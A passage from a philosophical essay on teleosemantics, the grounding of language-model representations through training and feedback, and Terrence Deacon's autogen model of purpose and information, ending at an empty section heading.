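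An organ can have a function of this kind and fail to perform it. A pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if damage stops it from secreting any. Calling this a malfunction only describes how such glands came to exist, and doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything about it.

Dretske explained error by distinguishing between having a function and performing it. A state can't carry the information that a cat is there when there is no cat, but it can have the function of carrying that information and fail to perform it. When a small fox triggers Joan's cat representation, the representation still means "cat" because the history that gave it its function hasn't changed.

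Evolution can't have given anyone a representation of carburettors, so most human concepts need another source of functions. Proposed sources include learning by reward and competition between connections in a developing brain, where some connections last and others wither, but none are copied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of original intentionality can't rely on functions that depend on someone's intentions. The selection may happen within a lifetime, but it can't be explained by anyone's purposes.

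### The frog and the pellet

When something small and dark moves across a frog's field of view, cells in its visual system fire and the frog snaps. In a pond, that object is usually a fly, but the frog also snaps at a pellet flicked past it by an experimenter. The frog gains nothing from the pellet, but whether its signal was false depends on what the signal represents.

Millikan starts with the parts of the frog that use the signal. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics* (2016), explains her distinction between the producer and the consumer of a sign with the alarm calls of monkeys. One monkey produces the call and others respond to it, and the call is true when their response would help them survive. In the frog, the consumers are the mechanisms that work the tongue and digest the catch. Snapping helped earlier frogs only when it brought in food, so the signal represents food, and a signal triggered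 by a pellet is false. The signal needn't be true most of the time. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn of danger, and on Millikan's view a slap would mean danger even if most slaps were false alarms, because the few that saved lives explain why beavers still slap.

Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. This doesn't settle what the frog's signal represents, because in the ponds where frogs evolved it indicated both small dark moving things and food, since those things were nearly always insects. Dretske discussed the same difficulty in bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which also takes them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet held over them can lead them up to their deaths. One could say that the inner magnet then misrepresents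 where the safe water is, or that it correctly represents the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske thought that nothing about so simple an organism makes one description right rather than the other. An animal that could recognise flies by sight or by their buzz, and could learn new signs of them, would be different, because flies would be what all those signs had in common. He later held that a state gets the kind of content beliefs have only when the animal learns to use it, which excludes an inborn reflex like the frog's.

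On Neander's theory, as Collier explains in *Seeing Past Causes*, a state that involves no concepts represents whatever it has the function of being caused by. An object's size, shape and movement affect the frog's cells, but its food value doesn't. The signal therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and it is true of the pellet even though the frog gets no food. The signal would be false if brain damage made the cells fire at something large. Collier contrasts this with theories on which a state represents whatever it has the function of covarying with (tending to occur together with). Food value might qualify on such a theory, because it can covary with the signal without causing it.

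These answers compete because selection does not seem to favor one description over another when both fit the same things. Where every small dark moving thing is a fly, frogs that snap at flies and frogs that snap at small dark moving things eat equally well. Fodor pressed this objection, and Marc Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, reports a consensus that none of the many replies is convincing. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on the Brains Blog, recounts a conversation in which three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University said it was accepted wisdom there that the whole project had failed, but calls them too harsh. The frog example gives some support to the post's view. History may leave the signal's content less precise than an English sentence, but on both Millikan's and Neander's theories, some firings of the cells are errors whatever anyone thinks about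 them.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into a molecule-for-molecule replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions come from history, his organs have no functions and his states have no content, so he doesn't believe that it is raining even when he says so and reaches for an umbrella.

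Many philosophers find this incredible and count it against teleosemantics. Davidson denied that Swampman has thoughts, and Millikan and others accept the result too, defending it by comparing beliefs with water. The liquid on Putnam's imagined planet behaves like water but isn't water, because its composition is different. Similarly, Swampman's states might be indistinguishable from beliefs but belong to another kind. The comparison is less helpful than it seems, because water's composition explains how it behaves, whereas Swampman behaves just as Davidson would have without sharing his history. A teleosemanticist can answer that history instead explains why people's inner states fit the world as well as they do, which in Swampman's case is a fluke.

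On Fodor's theory, Swampman has thoughts from the start, because horses would cause his HORSE symbol by the same laws as in anyone else. He would presumably also have thoughts on an account based on self-maintenance, since he breathes, digests and heals. Of these three approaches, only teleosemantics implies that he has no thoughts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply the case to machines by imagining a language model whose randomly set weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. The two models would give the same answers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained model's states refer to nothing, because no training selected them. Even brief training would begin to give those states functions. An ordinary copy of a trained model, by contrast, has its weights because the original had them, so it seems to inherit the original's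 history much as an animal inherits its ancestors'.

### What training keeps and discards

Training changes a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's errors. If *w* stands for all the weights and *L* for the loss, each step of gradient descent replaces *w* with *w* − η∇*L*(*w*). The gradient, ∇*L*(*w*), points in the direction in which a tiny change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, so the algorithm moves them the opposite way. The learning rate η controls how far they move.

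Suppose a model is given "The capital of France is" and assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. A training step that raises the probability to 0.25 cuts the loss to about 1.39. The step adjusts the weights to favour "Paris" and weakens patterns that favoured "London" in this context. After many such steps, the network has its connections because of how they affected earlier predictions.

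That resembles Wright's formula, in which a thing is there because of what it does. But gradient descent works on a single network, which leaves no offspring, and it calculates the best small change without comparing rival networks and discarding the worse ones. Someone who thinks selection needs competing variants can reasonably deny that this is selection, though if learning by reward gives an animal's states their functions, there is little reason to deny that gradient descent can do the same for a network's states.

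Training on feedback looks more like selection, because the model produces real variants. It writes several answers to a question, and people say which they prefer. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers train a second network to predict these preferences and use its prediction as a reward, *r*. The algorithm then adjusts the model to raise the average of *r* − β*D*, where *D* measures how far the model has moved from its earlier behaviour and β sets the size of the penalty. This adjustment strengthens whatever made the preferred answers likely and weakens whatever made the others likely, after which the answers themselves play no further part.

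The people who give the feedback already have intentional states, so this process can't explain how intentionality first arose. It might still give a particular machine states with content of their own. Breeders chose sheepdogs for human purposes, yet a sheepdog can see a sheep without a breeder interpreting what it sees. The vending machine's state Q came to stand for balboas in Panama because its meaning depended on its current users, whereas a function from training stays the same whoever uses the model afterwards.

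### A credit score and what it was for

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever use functions more narrowly, to explain how a system applies a description to something. They explain what the bank's network means by "high risk" through its causal history, but this does not explain what makes the network apply the description to a particular customer, Lucie. The list "Lucie, high risk" mentions a person and a property without claiming that she has the property. They hypothesize that a system predicates the property of the person because of the function of its state, and they consider a similar explanation of how a system could commit itself to a claim.

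Functions might also help answer a question Lucie asks the bank. She points to a neuron in the middle of the network with an output of 13,483 and asks what that number means. The bank says it means nothing by itself. On a teleosemantic theory, the number represents some fact about her only if training preserved that part of the network because it carried information about facts of that kind.

But the final score raises the same problem as the frog. Because the programmers trained the network to match human assessors, its output of 550 might represent Lucie's creditworthiness or the rating an assessor would have given her. This kind of training can't determine which, just as life in a pond full of flies can't determine whether the frog represents flies or small dark moving things.

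### The vector grounding problem

Older AI programs processed symbols, while language models process vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that Harnad's question about symbols applies to vectors too. They use a thought experiment by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It has never connected the castaways' talk of coconuts with an actual coconut, and its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the castaways.

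Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that "grounding" covers several different relations. A representation of dogs may have:

- referential grounding, which connects it to dogs
- sensorimotor grounding, which connects it to other representations, such as the sight of a dog or the movements of stroking one
- relational grounding, which connects it to words such as "pet" and "furry"
- communicative grounding, through which two speakers make sure that they mean the same thing by "dog"
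- epistemic grounding, which connects it to a store of facts about dogs.

Only referential grounding connects a representation to dogs themselves. Harnad's own solution was sensorimotor, and it does not explain why the sensory representation is about a dog. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

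Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. They think text can supply the information through a chain of speakers and writers, like the one that connects people today to Plato.

The function is harder to establish, because a model's immediate task in training is to predict tokens, and success at that depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on feedback. They describe judges who rank pairs of answers solely by truthfulness. Training on those rankings preserves states that help the model get facts right, which depends on the world. A state that leads to a false answer has failed at its function, so these models could misrepresent things. More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone may be enough in limited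 domains such as board games. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so tracking the situation can be the most efficient way to predict the text.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin took a stricter view in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*. He argued that a pure language model can't represent concrete objects because it performs only linguistic tasks. A chatbot whose tasks concern the world outside language is a better candidate. It could acquire human concepts without senses, just as a patient can have thoughts about arthritis while relying on doctors to know exactly what it is.

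Grindrod finds it odd that feedback should determine whether a model has intentionality, since it is a marginal procedure that doesn't explain why models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that reference and impressive performance are separate matters, and that quite simple organisms have states with content. This seems right. Their account makes bodies less important than one might expect. In SayCan, an early system that used a language model to direct a robot, the robot's successes and failures did not retrain the language model, so on their view connecting it to a robot gave its words no new reference. In a later Brains Blog post about the paper, they discuss newer robots whose training rewards successful action, and which they think do acquire functions of this kind. They also suggest that a model's contents may not match any human concepts.

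The argument is weakest where it moves from approval to truth. Judges can reward only what they take to be true. When they are right, a state that tracks the facts earns the same reward as one that tracks what they will believe, but when they are wrong, the second earns more. The frog, by contrast, gains nothing by mistaking pellets for flies. The problem is smaller when the reward depends on an outcome, such as whether a program runs or crashes, though even then a state may track the test rather than its purpose.

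Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog post, objected that engineers also tune the controllers that keep machinery at a steady temperature or speed, so that the controllers' inner states guide successful behaviour. Kryszak asked what makes a language model different. A teleosemanticist could accept that some of those states have simple contents. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a language model's states can refer, and explicitly don't claim that the model understands, knows anything or has a mind.

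### Does selection presuppose purpose?

Deacon's side objects to starting with selection at all. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) point out that natural selection needs more variants than can survive. Organisms have to produce those variants, which takes work that they must organise against the general tendency of ordered things to decay. Deacon and García-Valdecasas regard this work as already directed at keeping the organism going and reproducing it. If so, selection can't be the source of purpose. They quote the biologist Colin Pittendrigh, who called reproduction the most general biological end and said that it helps to cause natural selection but doesn't cause itself.

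Deacon and García-Valdecasas grant that selection can explain away the appearance of design in a particular adaptation, and that may be all a teleosemanticist needs. Given a population of frogs that reproduce, selection explains why frogs have cells that respond to small dark moving things, and so what those cells are for. This explanation can take reproduction for granted, just as a historian can explain why one candidate won an election without explaining how the country came to hold elections. Neander's definition refers to ancestors, genes and reproduction, but a teleosemanticist can treat reproduction as complicated chemistry that has no purpose until selection begins to act on it.

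In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus into a test tube with raw materials and an enzyme that copies RNA, then repeatedly moved a little of the mixture to a fresh tube. Strands that were copied faster took over, and over many transfers the RNA became much shorter. Both sides can accept that selection occurred among molecules that did nothing to maintain themselves, but Deacon and García-Valdecasas could answer that the experimenters and the enzyme did the organised work. A language model is similar. Gradient descent needs no reproduction, but people supply the power, the hardware and the measure of success.

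The remaining disagreement is about whether a function has to benefit something. Deacon and García-Valdecasas hold that end-directed work always benefits some recipient, directly or indirectly. A frog that never catches flies will starve. A pattern of weights that lowers the loss lasts until the next step of training, but it is hard to see how that benefits the network. Teleosemanticists who rely on history alone don't need the network to benefit, since for them a function is only a certain kind of causal past. Deacon thinks that without a beneficiary, such a past gives no reason to call one outcome a success and another a failure. He therefore has to explain how matter without interests could give rise to something that has them.

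## Deacon's account of purpose: from heat flow to the autogen

In *Incomplete Nature* (2011), his main work on the subject, Deacon tries to explain how purpose, meaning and experience could have come from matter that had none of them. He starts with chemistry because he thinks something much simpler than a bacterium could act on its own behalf.

### Causes that are not there

Someone who packs an umbrella does so because of rain that hasn't fallen and may never fall. Deacon thinks that functions, purposes and thoughts are all incomplete in this way, because each depends on something outside it that may not exist. He coined the word "ententional" for such phenomena and "absential" for the missing element. Logan (2012), in *Review and Précis of Terrence Deacon's Incomplete Nature*, quotes Deacon's list of them, which includes thoughts that have contents, functions that can be fulfilled and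 values that have a self that can benefit or be harmed. Intentionality is therefore one case among several, and some of the others occur in organisms without brains.

Physics does not seem to allow something absent to be a cause. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 157*, a podcast interview with Deacon, the host describes driving ten hours with his wife to a friend's memorial service. A physicist could in principle describe every movement of the car without mentioning the service. But if the service caused the drive, a later event caused an earlier one. Spinoza likewise objected that explanations by purpose treat an effect as a cause.

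The couple's thought about the service came before the drive and seems to have caused it, as the usual reply says. But this reply assumes that a thought can be about something, which is what Deacon wants to explain. He compares the problem to the history of zero. Europeans long had no good way to write zero, and arithmetic became far more powerful once they adopted one. The analogy helps only if Deacon can handle absences as precisely as mathematicians handle zero, which he tries to do with the idea of a constraint.

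### Constraints as absences

In a passage that Logan quotes, Deacon describes constraint as "what is not exhibited, but could have been". When a cylinder wall keeps steam from spreading sideways, for example, the constraint is the sideways movement that doesn't happen. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, define constraint as a reduction in a process's degrees of freedom, the ways it can vary. For Deacon, the wall produces this reduction, which differs slightly from calling the wall itself a constraint.

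His definition also covers cases without a wall. Water draining from a bath could move in countless ways, but colliding currents slow each other down, and soon most of the water is circling in the same direction. The whirlpool contains only water, and it is a whirlpool because the water no longer moves in most of the ways it could. Similarly, the heart and lungs keep the ratio of oxygen to carbon dioxide in the blood within a narrow range. The constraint is the limit on that ratio, not any single organ.

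Constraints supply no energy, but they determine what work the energy does, and making them takes work. The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues pointed out that this allows a cycle in which constraints direct energy into work and the work produces more constraints. Michael Polanyi had made a related point in 1968. When a machine breaks down or an animal dies, the laws of physics and chemistry apply to it as before, but the limits within which they operate have changed. For example, a corpse decomposes through reactions that the living body had prevented.

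Deacon also uses constraints to explain why purposes are general. A driver who intends to reach the other side of town hasn't decided on every turning, and can take another road if one is closed. The intention rules out most destinations but leaves the details open. Natural selection similarly limits what an animal's blood has to do, but different molecules can satisfy that limit. Vertebrates carry oxygen in several kinds of haemoglobin, which contains iron, while many invertebrates use a molecule that contains copper. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce had already said that a final cause, or purpose, brings about a general kind of result without requiring a particular route. García-Valdecasas and Deacon agree, but add that a general description can't have any effect unless some physical constraint embodies it.

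One might object that the wall holds back the steam, and the movements it prevents do nothing. Deacon can accept that every force comes from something present. He thinks the outcome still depends on which possibilities are ruled out, and quite different materials can rule out the same ones. Philosophers dispute whether this gives absences any causal power of their own, but the chemistry of his model doesn't depend on the answer.

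### Three levels of dynamics

*Incomplete Nature* sorts processes into three levels, each dependent on the one below. At the lowest level, which Deacon calls homeodynamic, things drift towards equilibrium and constraints disappear. An ice cube, which holds water molecules in a rigid lattice, melts in a drink for much the same reason that ink spreads through water.

At the next level, which Deacon calls morphodynamic, constraints arise without anyone imposing them. This is self-organisation, and his standard example is convection. When a thin layer of oil is only slightly warmer at the bottom than at the top, heat passes upwards from molecule to molecule. With stronger heating, the warm oil at the bottom becomes light enough to rise, and cooler oil sinks. At first the two flows obstruct each other. Arrangements with less obstruction carry more heat and displace the rest, until the layer has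 divided into roughly hexagonal cells, which last only as long as the heating continues.

The order in the oil therefore doesn't conflict with the second law of thermodynamics, according to which the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. The cells form because they carry heat to the surface faster. Deacon and García-Valdecasas connect this faster heat flow with the principle that driven systems tend to produce entropy as fast as possible. Physicists disagree about how widely that principle holds, but it isn't needed to explain why convection cells form.

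At the highest level, which Deacon calls teleodynamic, two or more self-organising processes maintain the conditions that the others need, so constraints last as well as arise. He defines a teleodynamic system as one that exists because of the consequences of its own continuance. This resembles Larry Wright's definition of a function, but Deacon looks for the consequences in the present organisation of a single system, whereas Neander and Millikan look for them in the lives of ancestors.

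### Stopping points and targets

Many lifeless processes head towards an end state. A thrown ball comes to rest on the ground, two magnets pull together until they touch, and sugar spreads through a cup of tea until the tea is equally sweet throughout. Deacon and García-Valdecasas call these *terminal* processes. Such a process changes in one direction until some quantity reaches its highest or lowest possible value, then stops. Nothing has to do any work to bring about the end state, and no goal is missed if it doesn't occur, as when the ball lodges in a gutter.

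A *target-directed* process ends in a state that the surroundings alone would not have produced. Examples include lifting the ball onto a shelf and putting on a coat to slow the loss of body heat. Such processes need work from a local source, and something inside the system determines where they stop. They don't always oppose the increase of entropy. Stirring tea brings it to the same end state it would have reached anyway, only sooner, but the stirring is still directed at an end because it changes what would otherwise have happened.

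A reviewer asked whether a hurricane might be target-directed, since it keeps its form for days. García-Valdecasas and Deacon replied that it isn't, because it uses up the energy differences that created it and does no work to prevent this. A refrigerator is harder to rule out, because it works against the natural flow of heat and stops at a temperature set by one of its own parts. The distinction between terminal and target-directed processes therefore separates organisms from machines only if one also asks where the target came from and who benefits when the system reaches it.

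Deacon and García-Valdecasas give three reasons why self-organisation alone is not life. First, it undermines itself. A whirlpool, for example, empties the bath faster and so ends sooner. Second, it has no self that determines its form. The hexagons in the oil result from the oil's properties and how it is heated, not from anything in the cells that specifies hexagons. Third, it can't replicate. A convection cell may stir up the oil beside it and start another cell there, but it has no inner record of its form to pass on.

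Yet organisms need self-organisation, because they have to keep producing order as the old order decays. They need a way to use self-organising processes without letting them run to their natural end.

### Building the autogen

Deacon's solution is the autogen, which he has been developing since 2006 and at first called the autocell. It combines two processes common in living things.

One of them is reciprocal catalysis. A catalyst is a molecule that speeds up a reaction without being used up. Suppose molecule A speeds up a reaction that turns some raw material, the *substrate*, into molecule B, and B speeds up a reaction that turns substrate into A. More A leads to more B, which leads to more A, so both increase faster and faster. The process ends when the substrate runs out or the catalysts drift too far apart to help one another.

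The other process is self-assembly. The proteins in a virus's shell fit together much as molecules in a crystal do, and if enough of them are nearby, they form a closed container without outside help. But a growing shell takes proteins out of the surrounding liquid. Unless something replaces them, growth slows and stops, perhaps before the shell has closed.

Deacon links the processes by supposing that the reaction that makes B also releases a by-product, G, which assembles into shells. Because G is most plentiful where catalysis is fastest, a shell will probably form there and close around some of the catalysts. The closed shell holds A and B together and keeps substrate out, so the reaction stops while plenty of substrate remains outside. The result is an inert particle that contains the catalysts needed to restart the reaction.

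If something breaks the shell in a place with enough substrate, both processes restart, and A and B produce more of each other and more G until a shell closes again. If the contents scatter widely, two shells may form where there was one. An opened autogen may also pick up foreign molecules. *A few notes on Deacon's autogen* (gbragafibra, 2024) quotes passages from a 2021 paper in which Deacon writes that a foreign molecule that takes part in the catalysis will tend to be copied along with the rest, while useless ones become rarer with each reproduction. Autogens could therefore vary and evolve by natural selection, although they have no genes.

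The two processes also stop each other, which is important. In the 1970s, Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster described the hypercycle, a ring of self-reproducing processes in which each promotes the next. García-Valdecasas and Deacon object that the members of a hypercycle only promote one another, so nothing prevents them from using up their resources. In the autogen, the shell that catalysis produces stops catalysis.

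Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe both reciprocal catalysis and self-assembly as self-organisation far from equilibrium. This fits reciprocal catalysis, which has to consume substrate to keep going, but it fits self-assembly less well. Self-assembly happens spontaneously and, on their own description, may end in an equilibrium where molecules join the shell as often as they leave it. The shell is then more like a crystal, which can last for years without a supply of energy, than a convection cell, which vanishes when the heating stops. The autogen can still repair itself, but it is less like an organism because it does no work while sealed.

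### One breach and its repair

Some simple equations show how the cycle could work. The equations and the numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from any experiment. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of A and B molecules at the site of a breach, *s* the number of substrate molecules nearby, and *g* the number of new shell molecules. Then

d*a*/d*t* = *ksb* − δ*a*

d*b*/d*t* = *ksa* − δ*b*

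d*g*/d*t* = *ksa*

The constant *k* is the speed of the catalysts, and δ is the rate at which they drift away. In the first equation, A increases as B converts substrate and decreases as A molecules escape. In the last, G appears whenever A helps to make a B. Each new A or B uses up one molecule of substrate.

Suppose that a sealed autogen holds 50 molecules of A and 50 of B. No substrate gets in and no catalyst gets out, so nothing changes. Then a knock removes 50 molecules from the shell and scatters most of the catalysts beyond reach, leaving ten of each. There are 1,000 substrate molecules nearby. If *k* is 0.0005, then *ks* is 0.5 per minute, and if δ is 0.1 per minute, the catalysts increase at a net rate of 0.4 per minute:

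*a* = *b* = 10*e*^(0.4*t*)

*g* = 12.5(*e*^(0.4*t*) − 1)

After about four minutes, *e*^(0.4*t*) reaches 5. There are then 50 molecules of A, 50 of B and 50 new shell molecules, which is just enough to fill the gap. If each shell molecule finds its place at once, the autogen closes and the reaction stops. It has the same composition as before the knock, though at least 80 of its 100 catalyst molecules are new. The repair has used about 100 substrate molecules and left 900 for later. (The calculation ignores the slight slowing as substrate runs down.)

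If G could not form a shell, catalysis would continue. A and B would multiply until only 200 substrate molecules were left. At that point *ks* would equal δ, so the catalysts would drift away as fast as they formed. After that their numbers would fall. By the time they had all gone, fewer than ten of the 1,000 substrate molecules would remain.

Repair can also fail. With only 100 substrate molecules nearby, *ks* is 0.05 per minute, which is less than δ. The ten remaining pairs of catalysts would make at most ten shell molecules before drifting away, and the gap would stay open. García-Valdecasas and Deacon accept that an autogen can perish this way. It would lose its organisation, though its matter and energy would still exist.

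The catalysts left over from the earlier autogen make another closed shell likely, and when that shell forms, it cuts off the substrate. Nothing in these equations refers to the future, and the closed shell doesn't pull the process towards itself. This answers Spinoza's objection, but it raises the question of what we add by saying that the autogen has a purpose.

### What the autogen is supposed to prove

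García-Valdecasas and Deacon think the purpose lies in the two processes' dependence on each other, which they call the "hologenic constraint". This dependence is not a property of A, B or G, and it can survive the replacement of every molecule. It also persists while the autogen is broken, so long as the pieces can still reassemble. The dependence makes repair possible and is preserved by it, so they conclude that it is its own beneficiary. Closing the shell is a success for the autogen and dispersal is a failure, whatever an observer thinks.

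Deacon and García-Valdecasas call the model a proof of principle that end-directed causation can arise from parts that have no ends. They also use it to answer the biologists Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea, who hold that a goal-directed thing is always guided by something outside it. Deacon and García-Valdecasas agree that each process in the autogen depends on conditions outside that process. But catalysis and self-assembly supply these conditions for each other, so the guidance comes from within the autogen as a whole.

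The model does show how one outcome could be special for a system without a designer or a history of selection. If the first autogen formed by chance, it would have a target from the moment its shell closed. On Neander's theory, however, the shell would have no function, just as Swampman's organs have none.

It is less clear that the outcome is good for the autogen. A closed shell preserves the system chemically, but a sceptic can describe the whole four-minute repair without saying that anything happened for the autogen's sake. García-Valdecasas and Deacon answer that the system exists because its activity preserves it, and that this circular relation is the simplest form of benefit. This is a reasonable definition of minimal benefit, but it doesn't show that survival matters to the autogen as it does to a person, and they don't claim that the autogen has any subjectivity.

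García-Valdecasas and Deacon also say that the autogen represents its own form, but only in the thin sense in which biologists say that DNA represents a protein. A person planning a journey has a model of places outside their body, and the simple autogen has nothing like that. They accept that much more theory and experiment is needed to get from the autogen's kind of representation to the person's. Deacon's aims in *Incomplete Nature* were also modest. Logan quotes him as saying that he wanted to clarify the principles that research on the origin of life should look for, not to explain that origin.

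### Thermostats, viruses and other materials

In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that purposive behaviour is behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which a system measures its distance from some value and acts to reduce that distance. Deacon and García-Valdecasas agree that a thermostat, which works this way, directs its behaviour towards the set temperature. But people chose that temperature for their own comfort. Switching the heating on and off also does not repair the thermostat's contacts if they corrode, whereas the autogen's activity rebuilds the parts that carry it out.

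A virus looks much more like an autogen. The polio virus, for example, is a protein shell around a strand of RNA, and it is inert outside a cell. To reproduce, it has to enter a cell, whose machinery copies the RNA and makes new shell proteins. The autogen has no RNA and needs no host, because its catalysts make both themselves and the shell. García-Valdecasas and Deacon consider viruses useful models because they lie on the border between chemistry and life. But they argue that copying alone doesn't set a standard of correctness. When a copy of an RNA strand differs from the original, they say, the difference counts as an error only to an observer, because nothing in the process corrects it. A teleosemanticist would reply that selection among the copies could supply the standard.

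In a post, gbragafibra objects that the autogen is inert, merely reacting to damage with no control over when it breaks. Organisms, by contrast, are always active and keep remaking their own boundaries. gbragafibra suggests a version in which catalysis also produces molecules that loosen the shell from inside, but admits that it is hard to explain how the balance between building and loosening would shift at the right moment. García-Valdecasas and Deacon concede that the autogen isn't alive as a constantly metabolising cell is, but they see its simplicity as an advantage because it leaves few candidates for the source of purpose. This is a fair way to isolate one ingredient of purpose, but if purpose requires continuous activity, the autogen lacks something essential.

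Deacon and García-Valdecasas also claim that autogenic organisation is multiply realisable. Many different molecules might be able to support it, and every repair already transfers it to new ones. Like computationalists, they don't think a purposive system has to be made of carbon. The two sides differ over what has to stay the same when the material changes. A computation such as addition only has to keep its sequence of steps, whereas an autogen has to keep a set of limits on the flow of energy and matter, and the work done within those limits has to rebuild them. An artificial system could be purposive on this account, but only if it did this work itself.

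### Simulation and experiment

Scientia's *Challenging the RNA-World*, a profile of Deacon's research, reports that no autogens are known, though he maintains that experiments could test whether they can exist. Deacon and García-Valdecasas insist that the autogen is more than a thought experiment because chemists could in principle build one. Nobody has yet done so, however, which makes the design weak support for a "proof of principle". Both of its component processes are familiar, but the link between them is untested. Chemists would have to find catalysts whose by-product forms a shell quickly enough to trap the catalysts and tightly enough to keep the substrate out.

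*Exploring Constraint* (Leijnen, Heskes and Deacon, 2016) describes a computer simulation called the Autogenic Automaton, in which particles of seven types move at random on a grid of 100 squares. At each time step, every particle has a one-in-ten chance of moving to a neighbouring square. Two of the types are catalysts, each of which catalyses the reaction that produces the other, and one of these reactions also releases shell particles. Shell particles join together when they meet and may later come loose, though larger clusters are less likely to lose a particle. A cluster can enclose catalysts and cut them off from the particles they act on.

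To measure constraint, the researchers used the entropy of the particles' positions:

*H* = −(1/log₂ 100) Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the proportion of the particles on square *i*. The value is 1 if the particles are spread evenly over the grid and 0 if they are all on one square. Particles spread evenly over ten squares give a value of 0.5. A lower value means more constraint, because the particles occupy less of the space open to them.

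One test of self-assembly alone started with 1,000 shell particles and averaged results over 100 runs. The particles became most concentrated when they came loose at a moderate rate. Clusters fell apart if particles came loose too easily. If particles hardly ever came loose, they got stuck in many small clusters, and none were left to make any cluster grow.

When Leijnen and colleagues coupled self-assembly to catalysis, they found that the combination could resist dissipation and reproduce its organisation in new particles. This supports Deacon's claim that the two processes can protect each other. The result is much weaker evidence for his thermodynamic claims, because the researchers left out heat and kinetic energy to keep the program simple and say they didn't aim for physical accuracy. The simulated particles have no energy to use up, and the computer keeps running whether or not a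 shell closes.

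## Deacon's account of meaning, and his verdict on language models

On Deacon's account, an autogen that repairs itself has a purpose, but it is not yet about anything beyond itself. To get from purpose to reference, he has to explain how one physical thing can carry information about another. In *Shannon-Boltzmann-Darwin*, Deacon (2008) argues that people use the word "information" for three different things, which he names after Claude Shannon, who founded information theory; Ludwig Boltzmann, the physicist who explained entropy statistically; and Charles Darwin.

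### Three layers of information

Suppose that a badly ventilated mine has a carbon monoxide gauge whose needle points to "clear", "low", "high" or "extreme". Over the years it has pointed to "clear" half the time, to "low" a quarter of the time, and to each of the others an eighth of the time. Shannon measured the uncertainty about such a signal, in bits, as

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of each reading. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and the gauge's uncertainty is 1.75 bits. A miner who sees the needle clearly removes all of it. If dust on the glass makes "high" and "extreme" look the same, he is left with one bit of uncertainty a quarter of the time, so a look at the gauge gives him 1.5 bits on average.

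These figures would be the same if the needle measured water pressure, or nothing at all. Shannon deliberately left out what a message is about. Deacon still finds a clue to meaning in Shannon's theory, because the information in a reading depends on what the needle could have shown but didn't.

The physical layer concerns how the needle got where it is. Inside the gauge, carbon monoxide reacts at an electrode and drives a current that moves the needle. Left alone, the needle would rest at "clear", so any other position is evidence that something did work on it. A needle at rest can be informative too, if gas could have moved it. In Deacon's example, a silent burglar alarm shows that nobody has broken in. (Silence from a disconnected alarm shows nothing.) He concludes that reference depends on the possibility of change through work, whether or not the change occurs.

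That possibility connects the needle to its surroundings, but not to one thing in particular. A failing component might also move it, and a repairer would take the same reading as a sign of the fault. The physics doesn't determine which cause is the signal and which is the noise. Deacon similarly points out that a typo spoils part of a message, but an employer can learn something about the typist from it.

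Deacon's third layer is normative: it involves a standard of success and failure. The miner stays alive by doing work, which requires breathable air, so he can use the reading well or badly. Deacon calls this layer Darwinian because natural selection produces organisms that can use physical traces in this way. In his view, conditions can be good or bad for an organism, but selection itself doesn't evaluate anything.

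Miners once used canaries for the same purpose as the gauge. A canary needs specific conditions to stay alive, so it is a sensitive detector of bad air. Its yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit, but it can warn a miner of danger before he starts gasping. As detectors, both the canary and the gauge need someone to read them. But the canary is also an organism, and unlike the gauge, it can respond to the state of its own body for its own sake. It does so if it struggles towards fresher air, whether or not a miner is watching.

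Deacon tries to explain error by comparing it with noise. A sender can protect a message against noise by repeating it, but reading a faulty gauge repeatedly won't reveal the fault. A second gauge that works on a different principle is more useful. It has its own quirks, but both gauges depend on the air they measure, so their agreement is evidence about the air. Another way to check a reading is to act on it and see whether the expected result follows. Organisms do this all the time, and a species whose responses fit its surroundings badly tends to die out.

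This is a good account of how to detect errors, but the gauge's reading of the air was wrong before anyone checked it. Agreement doesn't guarantee truth either, since, as Deacon mentions, propagandists make a single source look like several independent ones. So checking can't be what makes a reading wrong. If anything in his theory does, it has to be the interests of whoever depends on the reading, as the normative layer implies.

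Although he relies on Darwin, Deacon rejects the teleosemantic view that a state's history of selection determines what it is about. Past matches between a state and the world make a present match more likely, he says, but they are not what the state is about now. Selection removes responses that worked badly in the conditions ancestors met, but it does not determine how the remaining responses will work in new conditions. A feature may therefore be useful in a way it was never selected for. Teleosemanticists accept this but say that the feature has no new function until selection begins to favour it for that use.

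### An autogen that samples its surroundings

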